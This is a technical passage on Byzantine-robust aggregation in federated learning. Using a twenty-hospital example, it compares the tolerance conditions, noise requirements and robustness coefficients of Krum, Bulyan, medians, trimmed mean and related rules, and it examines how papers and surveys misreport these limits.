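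Krum's tolerance condition, n ≥ 2f + 3, comes from counting neighbours. At most f of an update's n − f − 2 nearest neighbours are Byzantine, so at least n − 2f − 2 are honest, and the proof needs this number to be at least one. If Krum selects a Byzantine update, that update's score is no higher than any honest update's, which limits its distance from its honest neighbours. An honest update may also have Byzantine neighbours, but at least one of its f + 1 non-neighbours is honest, so those Byzantine neighbours are no farther away than some honest update. Blanchard and colleagues can therefore bound the error using only distances between honest updates.

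For twenty hospitals, the condition allows f = 8, or 40%. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether the condition could be relaxed. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) shows that a version that ignores the f farthest updates, instead of the f + 1 farthest, tolerates any f below n/2, or up to nine of the twenty hospitals.

Krum's original theorem has a second condition, which concerns noise. Let g be the true gradient, and let σ be the typical error of an honest client's estimate in each of the d parameters, so that the expected squared length of the whole error is dσ². The theorem requires η(n, f)·√d·σ < ‖g‖, where

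η(n, f) = √( 2 × ( n − f + [ f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ] / (n − 2f − 2) ) )

For n = 20 and f = 5, the fraction is 415/8, the outer bracket is 66.875, and η is about 11.6. With the same n, the denominator falls to 2 at f = 8 and η rises to 28.4, while even at f = 0 η is 6.3.

In a model with a million parameters, √d is 1,000, so with five Byzantine hospitals the gradient's length must be more than 11,500 times σ. If the gradient were spread evenly over the parameters, each component would have to be more than 11.6 times the typical error in one client's estimate of it.

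Clients can reduce the error by averaging over more examples, since a batch of b examples divides σ by √b. If the error from a single example is as long as the gradient, each honest client needs a batch of 134 examples when f = 5 and 809 when f = 8. The gradient shrinks as the model improves, while the noise may not. Once the gradient is a tenth as long as the error from a single example, the required batches are a hundred times larger, at about 13,400 and 80,800.

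When both conditions hold, Krum's expected output F points roughly along the gradient g and satisfies ⟨F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)·‖g‖², where sin α = η·√d·σ/‖g‖. If the gradient is twice as long as the condition requires, sin α is 1/2, and the output on average makes at least half as much progress along the gradient as the gradient itself would. The theorem also bounds the output's second, third and fourth moments, which limits rare, very large steps.

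To extend their result from a single round to a whole training run, Blanchard and colleagues assume IID data, step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, and a smooth cost function that slopes back towards the centre when the parameters become very large. They conclude that the model reaches a region where the gradient's norm is at most about η·√d·σ. Inside that region, the Byzantine clients can use the noise to bias the server's choice. This bound is almost two and a half times as large with eight Byzantine hospitals as with five, so although Krum is said to tolerate both ratios, the model may stop improving much earlier at the higher one.

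### Bulyan

Krum compares whole vectors, so an attacker can hide a large error in a single parameter. Suppose the honest updates have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of a million parameters. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 2,000,000. A Byzantine hospital takes the average of the fifteen honest updates, which has a squared distance of about 933,000 from each of them, and adds 900 to one parameter. The squared distance rises to about 1,743,000, which is still less than the distance between two honest updates, so Krum selects the Byzantine update even though one parameter is off by 900 standard deviations. Krum's theorem does not rule this out, because with f = 5 it applies only if the gradient is longer than about 11,500, and an error of 900 would hardly change the direction of such a gradient.

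El Mhamdi and colleagues introduced Bulyan in 2018 to address this weakness of distance-based rules. It has two stages. In the first, the server repeatedly runs a rule such as Krum, each time moving one update from the pool it received to a set of selected updates. In the second, for each parameter, the server averages the selected values closest to their median. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes a version in which the first stage selects n − 2f − 2 updates and the second averages n − 4f − 2 values for each parameter.

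These two numbers explain Bulyan's tolerance condition, n ≥ 4f + 3. All f Byzantine updates may remain in the pool until the end of the first stage, so Krum needs at least 2f + 3 updates there each time it runs. After n − 2f − 3 removals, exactly 2f + 3 are left, which is enough for one last run. The server can therefore select n − 2f − 2 updates in total. All f Byzantine updates may also be among those selected. For the median of each parameter to stay within the range of the honest values, the selected set must have an honest majority, and so contain at least 2f + 1 updates. Combining the two requirements gives n − 2f − 2 ≥ 2f + 1, or n ≥ 4f + 3. (*FedGraM* (2025) gives the number selected as n − 2f, but Krum would then have only 2f + 1 updates left to choose from in its last run, two fewer than its theorem requires.)

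For twenty hospitals, the condition allows four to be Byzantine (f = 4), or 20%. The first stage then selects ten updates, and the second averages two values for each parameter. Tolerating five Byzantine hospitals would require at least 23 hospitals in total.

In return for this lower ratio, Bulyan protects every parameter. In the attack above, the median of the altered parameter stays among the honest values, and a value 900 standard deviations away is not among the closest to it. More generally, the server never averages a value farther from the median than every honest value. However, Bulyan does not relax the noise condition. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* assigns it the same factor as Krum, about 9.5 for n = 20 and f = 4. Bulyan's published maximum is half Krum's in this case, but a hospital that cares about errors in individual parameters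 might reasonably prefer Bulyan.

### Coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses two rules that treat each parameter separately, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean. The trimmed mean removes the largest and smallest fraction β of the values and averages the rest.

The two rules can give quite different results. In the earlier example with nine honest values of 2 and eleven values of −1, of which five are Byzantine, the median is −1 although the honest average is 0.8. Krum also selects −1. With β = 25%, the trimmed mean removes five values of −1 and five of 2, which leaves six of −1 and four of 2, so it returns 0.2. This is smaller than the honest average, but it still moves the model in the right direction.

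Yin and colleagues ask how the final error depends on the amount of data. In their setting, n clients each hold N examples from the same distribution. They show that for strongly convex problems, in which the cost function is shaped like a bowl, no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than the order of

(f/n)/√N + 1/√(nN)

The first term is the Byzantine share multiplied by the noise in one client's gradient. The second is the error that would remain if all the clients were honest. Ignoring logarithmic factors and dependence on the number of parameters, the trimmed mean achieves this rate if the trimming fraction β is at least f/n but not many times larger.

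The theorem for the trimmed mean holds if f/n ≤ β ≤ 1/2 − ε for some positive ε and the gradients are sub-exponential in each parameter, which roughly means that extreme values are exponentially rare. The error bound is proportional to d/ε, and its Byzantine term is proportional to β/ε. If β is 25%, ε is at most 0.25, so β/ε is at least 1. If β is 49%, ε is at most 0.01, so β/ε is at least 49. The theorem thus covers ratios arbitrarily close to one half, but the error bound grows without limit as they approach it.

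Unlike the trimmed mean, the median does not need a trimming fraction, and it requires weaker assumptions about extreme values. The gradient must have bounded variance, and each of its components must have an absolute skewness of at most S, where absolute skewness is the average cubed distance from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. The median has an extra error of order 1/N because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. This error does not matter if N, the number of examples per client, is at least about as large as the number of clients.

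The tolerance condition for the median is much stricter than f < n/2. In the notation used here, it is

f/n + √( d·log(1 + nN·L̂·D) / (n − f) ) + 0.4748·S/√N ≤ 1/2 − ε

L̂ limits how fast the gradient can change, and D is the diameter of the region where the server searches for a model. The first term is the collusion ratio, and the second and third terms lower the ratio that can be tolerated to below one half.

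The second term is large unless there are many more clients than parameters. At a collusion ratio of 25%, it must be at most 1/4, so the number of honest clients must be at least 16d times the logarithm. A model with a million parameters would need 16 million honest clients even if the logarithm were only 1.

For twenty hospitals, five of them Byzantine, the theorem gives no guarantee, even if the model has just one parameter. Its lower bound on the probability of success is 1 − 4d/(1 + nN·L̂·D)^d. With 15 honest hospitals, this bound is above zero only if the second term in the theorem's condition is greater than 0.30. Adding the collusion ratio of 0.25 takes the total past the limit of one half.

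The third term can also require a lot of data from each client. Yin and colleagues prove that the skewness is at most 480 in a simple linear regression. If it were that high, each client would need more than 200,000 examples, even with no Byzantine clients. The true skewness may be much lower, and the median may work well with twenty hospitals, but this theorem does not guarantee that the median will.

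The number of parameters, d, matters much less in a scheme with a single round of communication. Each client trains a model to completion on its own data, and the server takes the coordinate-wise median of the finished models. Yin and colleagues' condition for this scheme depends on d only through its logarithm. With a million parameters, 1,000 examples per client and a collusion ratio of 25%, around 300 clients would keep the corresponding term below 1/4. However, they prove this result only for quadratic loss functions.

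The size of the error also depends on the assumptions about skewness and extreme values. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) considers the case where the only assumption is that the variance in every direction is at most σ². The error of both the median and the trimmed mean can then be of order σ√(d·f/n), while the best estimators achieve σ√(f/n). For a million parameters, the two differ by a factor of 1,000.

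### Averaging in groups

The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, also tolerates any f below n/2. If a point is already far from the honest updates, moving it one unit farther away adds nearly one unit to its distance from each of the n − f honest updates and subtracts at most one unit from its distance to each of the f Byzantine updates. The total distance therefore increases when honest clients are in the majority, so Byzantine clients cannot pull the geometric median arbitrarily far away.

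In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017), the server divides the clients into groups, averages the gradients within each group, and takes the geometric median of the averages. Averaging within groups is meant to reduce noise, since the average of s independent honest gradients has 1/s the variance of one gradient.

The drawback is that a single Byzantine client can set its group's average to any value. If n clients form groups of s, there are n/s averages, and f Byzantine clients in different groups corrupt f of them. The corrupt fraction is then s·f/n, which is s times the collusion ratio. If the twenty hospitals form ten pairs, five Byzantine hospitals can corrupt five of the ten averages, and a ratio of 25% becomes 50%. To be safe in the worst case, the server needs more than 2f groups, so ten pairs are enough for f = 4 but not for f = 5, which needs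 at least eleven groups.

Yin and colleagues point out that the method fails if every group contains even one Byzantine client. They give its error as order √(f/n)/√N + 1/√(nN), whereas the best possible rate has f/n in place of √(f/n). With 1% Byzantine clients, the first term is ten times as large as in the best possible rate.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2022) designed a method called bucketing for non-IID data. The server shuffles the clients into random groups, averages each group, and passes the averages to a rule such as Krum or the median. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) agree in *Fixing by Mixing* that bucketing reduces the variance of the honest inputs in expectation, but object that it greatly weakens the worst-case guarantee.

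Random grouping makes the worst case less frequent, but it may still be common. A random pairing of twenty hospitals puts the five Byzantine ones in five different pairs with probability 8,064/15,504, or about 52%. If the server draws new pairs every round, half of the averages are corrupt in about half of the rounds. With two Byzantine hospitals, pairing can raise the corrupt fraction from 10% to at most 20%, which leaves a safe majority. Bucketing therefore makes most sense when the collusion ratio is well below the limit of the aggregation rule applied after it.

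### Centered clipping

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed centered clipping in 2021. The server starts from a reference point, such as the previous round's aggregate. If an update is farther than τ from the reference point, the server shortens the difference to τ. It then averages the differences, adds the result to the reference point, and may repeat the process from the new point. A Byzantine client can move the result by at most τ/n in each pass.

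Suppose that the fifteen honest hospitals all send the same value, and the five Byzantine ones always push the reference point away from it as hard as they can. If the reference point is a distance D from the honest value, and D is less than τ, the honest hospitals contribute 15D in one direction and the Byzantine ones 5τ in the other. Repeated passes move the reference point until the two cancel out, at D = τ/3. In general the error is τ·f/(n − f), which rises from τ/9 at a collusion ratio of 10% to 0.82τ at 45%.

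The error remains even though the honest hospitals agree. A smaller τ would reduce it, but the server would then need more passes to reach an honest value far from the reference point. The guarantee therefore depends on a good reference point and a τ that suits the honest clients' noise, as well as on the collusion ratio. Li and colleagues include centered clipping among the schemes whose guarantees are limited and often rest on strong assumptions.

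### A common scale

The theorems for these rules are hard to compare because some concern the direction of one update, others concern the error of the final model, and they make different assumptions about the data. Allouah and colleagues introduced (f, κ)-robustness to measure the rules on a common scale. Its bound must hold for every possible set of vectors, so it involves no assumptions about noise, skewness or the number of parameters.

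They also show what κ means for training. Suppose each honest client computes an exact gradient on all its data, and the average squared difference between the honest clients' gradients and their mean is never more than G². After T rounds of gradient descent with an (f, κ)-robust rule, the server can pick out a model at which the honest clients' average gradient satisfies

‖gradient‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L·(initial loss − minimum loss)/T

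L limits how fast the gradient can change. The second term disappears as training continues, but the first does not. If the honest clients all have the same gradients, G is zero and any finite κ is enough, but otherwise the size of κ matters.

Real clients usually compute gradients on small batches, which adds noise. Allouah and colleagues therefore also analyse a version with momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its recent gradients. The noise terms in their bound on the expected error then shrink towards zero over time, leaving an error of at most 36κG². In Krum's original theorem, by contrast, the batch size sets a limit beyond which the guarantee no longer applies, however long training continues.

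The table compares the lower limit on κ, f/(n − 2f), with the values proved sufficient for particular rules, all calculated here for twenty hospitals (n = 20). The values for the medians and the trimmed mean are based on results from Allouah and colleagues, and those for Krum and MultiKrum on results from Bareilles and colleagues. The table uses the version of Krum that tolerates any f below n/2.

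| Rule | f = 2 (10%) | f = 5 (25%) | f = 8 (40%) | f = 9 (45%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.125 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.84 | 4.5 | 36 | 148.5 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 5.1 | 9 | 36 | 121 |
| Krum | 6.6 | 8.7 | 17.5 | 32.1 |
| MultiKrum, averaging n − f updates | 2.6 | 5.8 | 17.3 | 32.1 |

All of these rules have a finite κ at f = 9, so each can be said to tolerate 45%. But the guarantees weaken well before that. With the trimmed mean, the bound on the length of the final gradient is about 1.8G at f = 2, 4.2G at f = 5, 12G at f = 8 and 24G at f = 9. Even for a rule that achieved the lower limit, κ would be 36 times as large at f = 9 as at f = 2.

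The trimmed mean does best at low collusion ratios. If the server removes f values from each end, at most f Byzantine values survive, and for each survivor the server has also removed an honest value at least as far from the honest average. So the number of values that can cause an error is proportional to f, and their size depends on the honest variance. This gives κ = 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)², which approaches zero as the Byzantine fraction does.

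Krum cannot match this because it returns a single client's update, including that client's noise. With one Byzantine client among 1,000, κ is at most about 0.006 for the trimmed mean, but Bareilles and colleagues prove that it is at least 0.998 for Krum. For twenty hospitals with f = 5, their lower bound for Krum is 1.5, three times the lower limit for any rule. Their proof uses a case equivalent to the one above, in which nine honest hospitals send 2 and everyone else sends −1. Krum outputs −1, which is 1.8 from the honest average, and the squared error of 3.24 is exactly 1.5 times the honest variance of 2.16.

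MultiKrum averages the m updates with the lowest Krum scores, which reduces the noise. Blanchard and colleagues suggested it but did not prove its resilience. Bareilles and colleagues call their result the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, although *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* had already proved a related property for a slightly modified version. For n = 20 and f = 5, Bareilles and colleagues show that the smallest valid κ for MultiKrum with m = 15 is between 2 and 5.8. The lower bound comes from a case in which five hospitals send −1, ten send 0 and five send just under 1. MultiKrum averages the last two groups and returns about 1/3. If the last group is Byzantine, the correct answer is −1/3.

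The values in the table are upper bounds, so they do not reliably rank the rules. At f = 9, the trimmed mean removes nine of the twenty values from each end and averages the middle two, which makes it identical to the median. Yet the table lists 148.5 for the trimmed mean and 121 for the median. The trimmed mean's bound is therefore higher than necessary, and the median's may be too.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

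Allouah and colleagues propose *nearest-neighbour mixing* to improve rules such as Krum and the median. Before applying the rule, the server replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, including the update itself. This reduces the differences between honest updates, as bucketing does, but unlike bucketing it does not let an extreme update contaminate the honest ones. At least n − f updates are honest, so a distant Byzantine update is never among an honest update's nearest neighbours.

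In the example with nine values of 2 and eleven of −1, mixing replaces each hospital's value with the average of the 15 nearest values, including its own. Each 2 is averaged with the other eight 2s and six of the −1s, which gives 0.8. Each −1 is averaged with the other ten −1s and four of the 2s, which gives −0.2. The median of the mixed values is −0.2, and Krum selects the same value. Since the honest average is 0.8, mixing reduces the error from 1.8 to 1, but the model still moves in the wrong direction.

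The general result is that if a rule is (f, κ)-robust, it becomes (f, κ′)-robust after mixing, with

κ′ ≤ 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f)

For a fixed κ, this bound is proportional to f when f is small. With mixing, κ′ therefore approaches zero as the Byzantine fraction does for Krum and the medians, a property the trimmed mean already has without mixing. With one Byzantine client among 1,000, the bound for Krum falls from about 5.8 to 0.055. Allouah and colleagues call the result optimal, meaning optimal up to a constant factor, because the lower limit is also proportional to f/n at low ratios.

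*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* simplifies the bound for Krum after mixing to 56f/(n − 2f), which is 56 times the lower limit. For twenty hospitals with f = 5, the more precise formula gives 26, compared with 8.7 for Krum on its own. The formula improves on the existing bound for Krum only if fewer than about 10% of the clients are Byzantine.

Mixing may still help at higher ratios. When Allouah and colleagues tested it with four Byzantine clients out of 17 (24%), it raised the worst accuracy of each of the four rules they tried, including the trimmed mean, whose κ was already of the optimal order. They suggest that an average-case analysis could explain the trimmed mean's improvement better than their worst-case analysis does.

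## How papers and surveys report the maximum

A claim that a scheme tolerates 45% Byzantine clients may come from a theorem, an assumption about the attacker, an experiment that tested no higher percentage, or a value the operator set in the software. Surveys sometimes put these different kinds of figures in a single column. In the example of the twenty hospitals, five Byzantine hospitals can be within a scheme's limit or beyond it, depending on which figure is used.

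### Proved, assumed, tested or set

Krum's maximum comes from a theorem by Blanchard and colleagues that requires 2f + 2 < n, where f is the number of Byzantine workers and n is the total number of workers. A proved maximum like this is cautious, because the rule may also survive ratios that the proof does not cover.

Parsa and colleagues learn each client's weight in the average along with the model, and their more recent resilience theorem requires 2f + 2 ≤ n. For twenty hospitals, this allows f = 9, compared with 8 for Krum, but the theorem assumes a weaker attacker, who cannot send a gradient longer than the longest honest one. They argue that the server can enforce this limit by shortening every update to at most a fixed length C. This works only approximately. If C is larger than the longest honest gradient, attackers can send longer gradients than the theorem allows, and if C is smaller,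 the server also distorts honest updates.

*ProDiGy* assumes f < N/2 in its description of the attacker, where N is the number of clients. Its evidence for robustness is experimental, from tests with 10 to 100 clients and Byzantine fractions of 10%, 20% and 30%. The scheme also needs f < N/2 to compute its scores. The server scores each client by adding up the squared distances from the client's update to its neighbours' updates, leaving out the f − 1 nearest and the f farthest. This leaves N − 2f distances, so with twenty hospitals there are ten if f = 5, two if f = 9 and none if f = 10. "Fewer than half" is therefore the range in which the scores exist, and a claim about accuracy at 45% would be an extrapolation from tests at 30%.

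This kind of assumption is common. Li and colleagues also assume an honest majority, and *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) describes a fixed Byzantine fraction below one half as a "standard assumption". Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, assume that the same clients are Byzantine in every round. They show that if the set of Byzantine clients could change from round to round, no algorithm could be guaranteed to converge to the best model. Readers cannot tell from a maximum of "below one half" which of these assumptions a paper makes.

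A maximum found by testing depends on where the experimenters stopped. Parsa and colleagues ran tests in which 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of 200 clients were attackers, so their largest test had 80 attackers, while their theorem's condition allows up to 99. They used five attacks and two image datasets, and another attack might succeed with fewer than 80 attackers.

Tests can also include more attackers than a theorem allows. With 200 clients, Bulyan's condition, n ≥ 4f + 3, allows 49 attackers, or 24.5%. Parsa and colleagues tested it with 40% attackers, and in one of these tests the attackers had swapped the labels on their training images. Bulyan was the best of the existing defences in that test, with an accuracy of 62.2%, compared with 70.5% for the new method. The usual version of Bulyan cannot run with f set to 80, which is 40% of 200, because it would have to average 200 − 320 − 2 = −122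 values for each parameter. The experimenters must have set it for fewer attackers or used another version. In either case, the result does not raise the maximum proved for Bulyan.

Finally, the reported maximum may be a setting. Krum and *ProDiGy* both take f as an input, and *ProDiGy* gives zero weight to the f clients with the lowest scores. In the learnable-weights scheme, the user chooses s, the largest number of clients that may have a non-zero weight, and t, the largest weight any client may have. With s = 15 and t = 1/15, the server must exclude five of the twenty hospitals and weight the rest equally. The user could also choose s = 8 and t = 1/8, which excludes twelve. The server would then discard 60% of the updates, but it would not be robust to 60% attackers, because the theorem still covers at most nine.

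### A survey's table of break points

*A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) compares 19 defences in a table with a column for the "break point", which it defines as the maximum number of Byzantine clients that a method can defend against. Three of the entries in that column are formulas, and the other 16 are "NA".

The three formulas, in which K is the number of clients, compare with the original conditions as follows.

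| Rule | Survey's entry | Entry for K = 20 | Original condition on n and f | Largest f for n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | (K − 2)/2K | 45% | n ≥ 2f + 3 | 8 (40%) |
| Coordinate-wise median | K/2 | 10 | f/n plus two other terms must be below 1/2 | at most 9 (45%) |
| Bulyan | (K − 3)/4K | 21.25% | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 4 (20%) |

The entry for Bulyan is correct. It comes to 4.25 hospitals, which rounds down to four.

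The table's entry for Krum is one client too high when the number of clients, n, is even. The theorem requires the Byzantine fraction, f/n, to be strictly less than (n − 2)/2n, but the table gives that bound as the break point. With 20 hospitals, the bound is 45%, or nine Byzantine clients, but the theorem allows only eight. With 21 hospitals, the bound is 9.5 clients, which rounds down to the correct maximum of nine.

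The entry for the median, K/2, is a number of clients, which fits the survey's definition of a break point, but the entries for Krum and Bulyan are fractions. K/2 is also too high, because ten Byzantine hospitals out of twenty are enough to control the median. The entry also omits the other two terms in Yin and colleagues' condition, which can lower the limit considerably.

The table's footnote explains the ticks and crosses in other columns but not "NA". It cannot mean that a method has no limit, because two of the "NA" entries are for methods based on the geometric median, which has a breakdown point of about one half. One of these is the method in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, where the limit depends on how many groups the server forms. That may be why Zhang and colleagues give no formula in K alone, but "NA" omits a limit that a user would need to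 know.

To their credit, Zhang and colleagues do warn about non-IID data. Their text explains that robust aggregation rules generally assume IID data, and the table has a cross against Krum, the median and Bulyan in the column for non-IID data. (A cross can mean either "not supported" or "not studied", which are rather different findings.)

However, the table leaves out the noise condition in Krum's theorem. It also has no column for the error that remains below the break point. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this error can persist for any *memoryless* rule, meaning one that uses only the current round's updates. On some problems with a bowl-shaped cost function, the final model's expected excess loss is at least of order

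δσ²/μ

where δ is the Byzantine fraction, σ² is the variance of an honest client's gradient and μ measures how steeply the bowl curves. More rounds of training do not remove this error. Krum, the median and Bulyan are all memoryless, so the result applies to all three formulas in the table. It does need a fairly large system, since δn must be at least 4(1 + log t) after t rounds. For 100 rounds that means 23 Byzantine clients, so this particular proof does not cover the twenty hospitals.

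Some of these rules can estimate the mean badly even without attackers, and a high breakdown point does not prevent this. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of an odd number of honest clients whose values are +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but Krum, the median and Bulyan all return +1 or −1, however many clients there are.

### Several figures for Krum

For twenty hospitals, the survey's formula puts Krum's maximum at nine. The original theorem allows eight, though the later variant of the rule allows nine. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves a guarantee for Krum combined with bucketing only if the Byzantine fraction is below 1/4, or fewer than five of the twenty hospitals. The same theorem's limit for the geometric and coordinate-wise medians is 1/2.

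Five hospitals out of twenty are exactly 1/4, so they are just outside the bucketing theorem but well inside Blanchard and colleagues' condition. The two results do not contradict each other, because they guarantee different things. Blanchard and colleagues' theorem concerns the direction of the expected output and applies only when the gradient is long compared with the noise. The bucketing theorem bounds the size of the error, however short the gradient is. If ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest updates, the expected squared distance between the output and the honest average is at most

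cδρ²

for some constant c. This bound shrinks to zero as the Byzantine fraction δ does, which Krum cannot achieve on its own.

Bucketing does not cause the lower limit, even though averaging in groups spreads the attackers' influence. The server chooses the group size to match the ratio, by dividing the rule's maximum by δ and rounding down. For Krum with twenty hospitals, this gives groups of four if one hospital is Byzantine and pairs if two are. If three or four are Byzantine, each group contains a single hospital, so bucketing only shuffles the updates and the theorem is in effect about Krum itself.

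This proof therefore requires a limit of 1/4 for Krum, but it does not show that Krum fails at 30%. Bareilles and colleagues' later bounds on the robustness coefficient are finite for Krum with up to nine Byzantine hospitals out of twenty, which suggests that the limit comes from the proof rather than from Krum itself. Other papers nevertheless repeat the limit. *Byzantine-Robust Loopless Stochastic Variance-Reduced Gradient* (2023), for example, lists Krum with bucketing at below 1/4 and both medians at below 1/2. Someone who read about Krum only there would think it tolerates about half as many attackers as the survey's table suggests.

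That list has one advantage over the survey's table, since it gives the constant c next to each maximum. For Krum and the geometric median, c does not grow with the number of parameters d, but for the coordinate-wise median it is of order d. The two medians therefore have the same maximum but very different guarantees for a model with a million parameters. Karimireddy and colleagues suspect that the factor of d comes from how they measure noise, and in their experiments the coordinate-wise median often did better than Krum. The constant is still worth reporting, if only to show how much the maximum leaves out of the comparison.

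### An inverted ratio

Conditions can also change when one paper restates another's theorem. Li and colleagues write that centered clipping is provably robust if the variance of the updates is bounded and K/M ≤ 0.15. K is the total number of clients and M is the number of Byzantine clients, so K/M is always at least 1 and the condition as written can never be met.

Li and colleagues presumably meant M/K ≤ 0.15, since the original paper by Karimireddy and colleagues uses the Byzantine fraction δ. The guarantee would then cover up to three of twenty clients. Li and colleagues' experiments use twenty clients, five of them (25%) Byzantine by default. Poor results for centered clipping in those experiments would be useful to know but would not contradict the theorem as they report it.

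### Rounding and denominators

Two percentages may not be comparable even when both come from theorems, because the number of clients must be a whole number. The table shows the largest f that each condition allows.

| Condition | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f below n/2 | 4 (40%) | 9 (45%) | 49 (49%) |
| n ≥ 2f + 3 (Krum, original theorem) | 3 (30%) | 8 (40%) | 48 (48%) |
| f below n/4 (Krum, bucketing theorem) | 2 (20%) | 4 (20%) | 24 (24%) |
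| n ≥ 4f + 3 (Bulyan) | 1 (10%) | 4 (20%) | 24 (24%) |

One paper could report 30% for Krum and another 48% from the same theorem, if the first assumed ten clients and the second a hundred. When n is even, the first two rows always differ by one client, which is ten percentage points in a group of ten but only one point in a group of a hundred. A percentage reported without n is therefore a poor guide to how many malicious clients a small deployment can tolerate.

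Rounding affects experiments too. *ProDiGy* includes tests with 30% Byzantine clients in groups of different sizes. Three attackers is the most that Krum's original condition allows among 10 clients, but among 100 clients it allows 48, so 30 attackers is well within the limit. Both tests exceed Bulyan's limit.

The denominator can also vary. An experimenter who adds four attackers to ten honest clients might report an attacker ratio of 40%, which is the number of attackers per honest client. The collusion ratio is 4/14, or 28.6%. In general, r attackers per honest client correspond to a collusion ratio of r/(1 + r), so a reported 100% would mean a collusion ratio of one half. Confusing the two ratios can change the conclusion about a scheme. With 14 clients, Krum's original condition allows five attackers, or 35.7%. Four attackers are within this limit, but anyone who compared 40% with 35.7%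 would conclude that they exceed it.

The collusion ratio also depends on whether the attacker takes over existing clients or adds fake ones. An attacker who takes over five of the twenty hospitals has a collusion ratio of 25%. If all twenty stay honest and the attacker registers five fake hospitals, the ratio is 5/25, or 20%. To control half of the clients, the attacker would have to take over ten hospitals or register twenty fake ones.

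All of these ratios count clients and ignore how much data each one holds. Li and colleagues assume equal-sized datasets and note that most studies of Byzantine robustness do the same. But ordinary federated averaging weights clients by dataset size, so a hospital with half of all the patients would have half of the total weight despite being only 5% of the clients.

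## How differences between clients' data lower the limit

When the honest clients' data differ, the limit on the collusion ratio can be well below one half, because an honest client with unusual data may look just like an attacker.

Suppose one model parameter concerns a rare disease that only five of the twenty hospitals treat. Ten others never see a case, so the parameter doesn't affect their errors and they send a gradient of 0 for it. The last five hospitals are Byzantine. If they also send 0, fifteen of the twenty values are 0, and the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all return 0. The model never learns about the disease, although no hospital has sent a suspicious value. The Byzantine hospitals could also claim to treat the disease and report invented cases. The server would then have two groups of five that contradict each other, and ten hospitals with no evidence either way.

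The rules can fail in this way even without attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with twenty honest clients, on data in which some digits were much rarer than others. With IID data, Krum and the coordinate-wise and geometric medians all reached about 98% accuracy. With non-IID data they reached between 80% and 90%, which corresponds to learning only the two or three most common digits, while a plain average stayed at almost 99%. Larger batches would not have helped, because they reduce the noise in each client's gradient but not the differences between clients' data.

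A guarantee therefore has to assume some limit on how much honest clients differ, as *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) points out. The collusion ratio a theorem allows depends on how the theorem measures these differences.

### Two measures of dissimilarity

The simpler measure is *G-gradient dissimilarity*. Let H be the set of honest clients, ∇Lᵢ(θ) the gradient of client i's loss at the model θ, and ∇L_H(θ) the average of the honest clients' gradients. The clients satisfy the condition if, for every θ,

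(1/|H|) Σ ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L_H(θ)‖² ≤ G²

where the sum is over the clients in H. The same G has to work for every possible model, including very bad ones.

Allouah and colleagues show that this can fail even for least-squares regression, one of the simplest learning problems. Their example has two honest clients and a model that predicts a target by multiplying the input by its one parameter, θ. The first client has a single data point with input 1 and target 0, so its loss is θ²/2 and its gradient is θ. The second has a single point with input 0 and target 1, so its prediction and gradient are 0 for every θ. The average gradient is θ/2, and each client's gradient is |θ|/2 away from it. The average squared distance is θ²/4, which exceeds any fixed G² once |θ| is large enough.

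The second measure, *(G, B)-gradient dissimilarity*, allows the differences to grow as the average gradient does:

(1/|H|) Σ ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L_H(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B²·‖∇L_H(θ)‖²

In the two-client example, the squared average gradient is also θ²/4, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B² = 1. Setting B = 0 in the condition gives the first measure.

G² limits how much the honest clients' gradients can differ at the best model for the group, where their average gradient is zero. If G is zero, that model suits every honest client. B² limits how fast the differences can grow as the model gets worse.

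### The limit of 1/(2 + B²)

Allouah and colleagues prove that the limit depends on B. Their theorem concerns problems in which the honest clients' average loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, with a curvature of at least μ, and G is greater than zero. An algorithm can guarantee a loss within ε of the minimum for every such problem only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)  and  ε ≥ (1/8μ) × f·G² / (n − (2 + B²)f)

For problems without this bowl shape, the squared length of the final gradient replaces the excess loss, and the constant is 1/4 instead of 1/(8μ).

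For twenty hospitals, five of them Byzantine, the factor f/(n − (2 + B²)f) is 5/(10 − 5B²). It is 0.5 when B² = 0, 1 when B² = 1 and 10 when B² = 1.9, and it diverges as B² approaches 2. The table gives the limit for several values of B².

| B² | Limit on f/n | Largest f below the limit for n = 20 | Error factor at f = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | no finite guarantee |
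| 4 | 1/6 | 3 | no finite guarantee |

This limit is separate from an aggregation rule's own maximum. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) analyses a class of rules, each with a maximum Byzantine fraction below 50%. A rule in this class with a maximum of 45% can still fail when 30% of clients are Byzantine if the clients' data differ enough.

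### Two indistinguishable worlds

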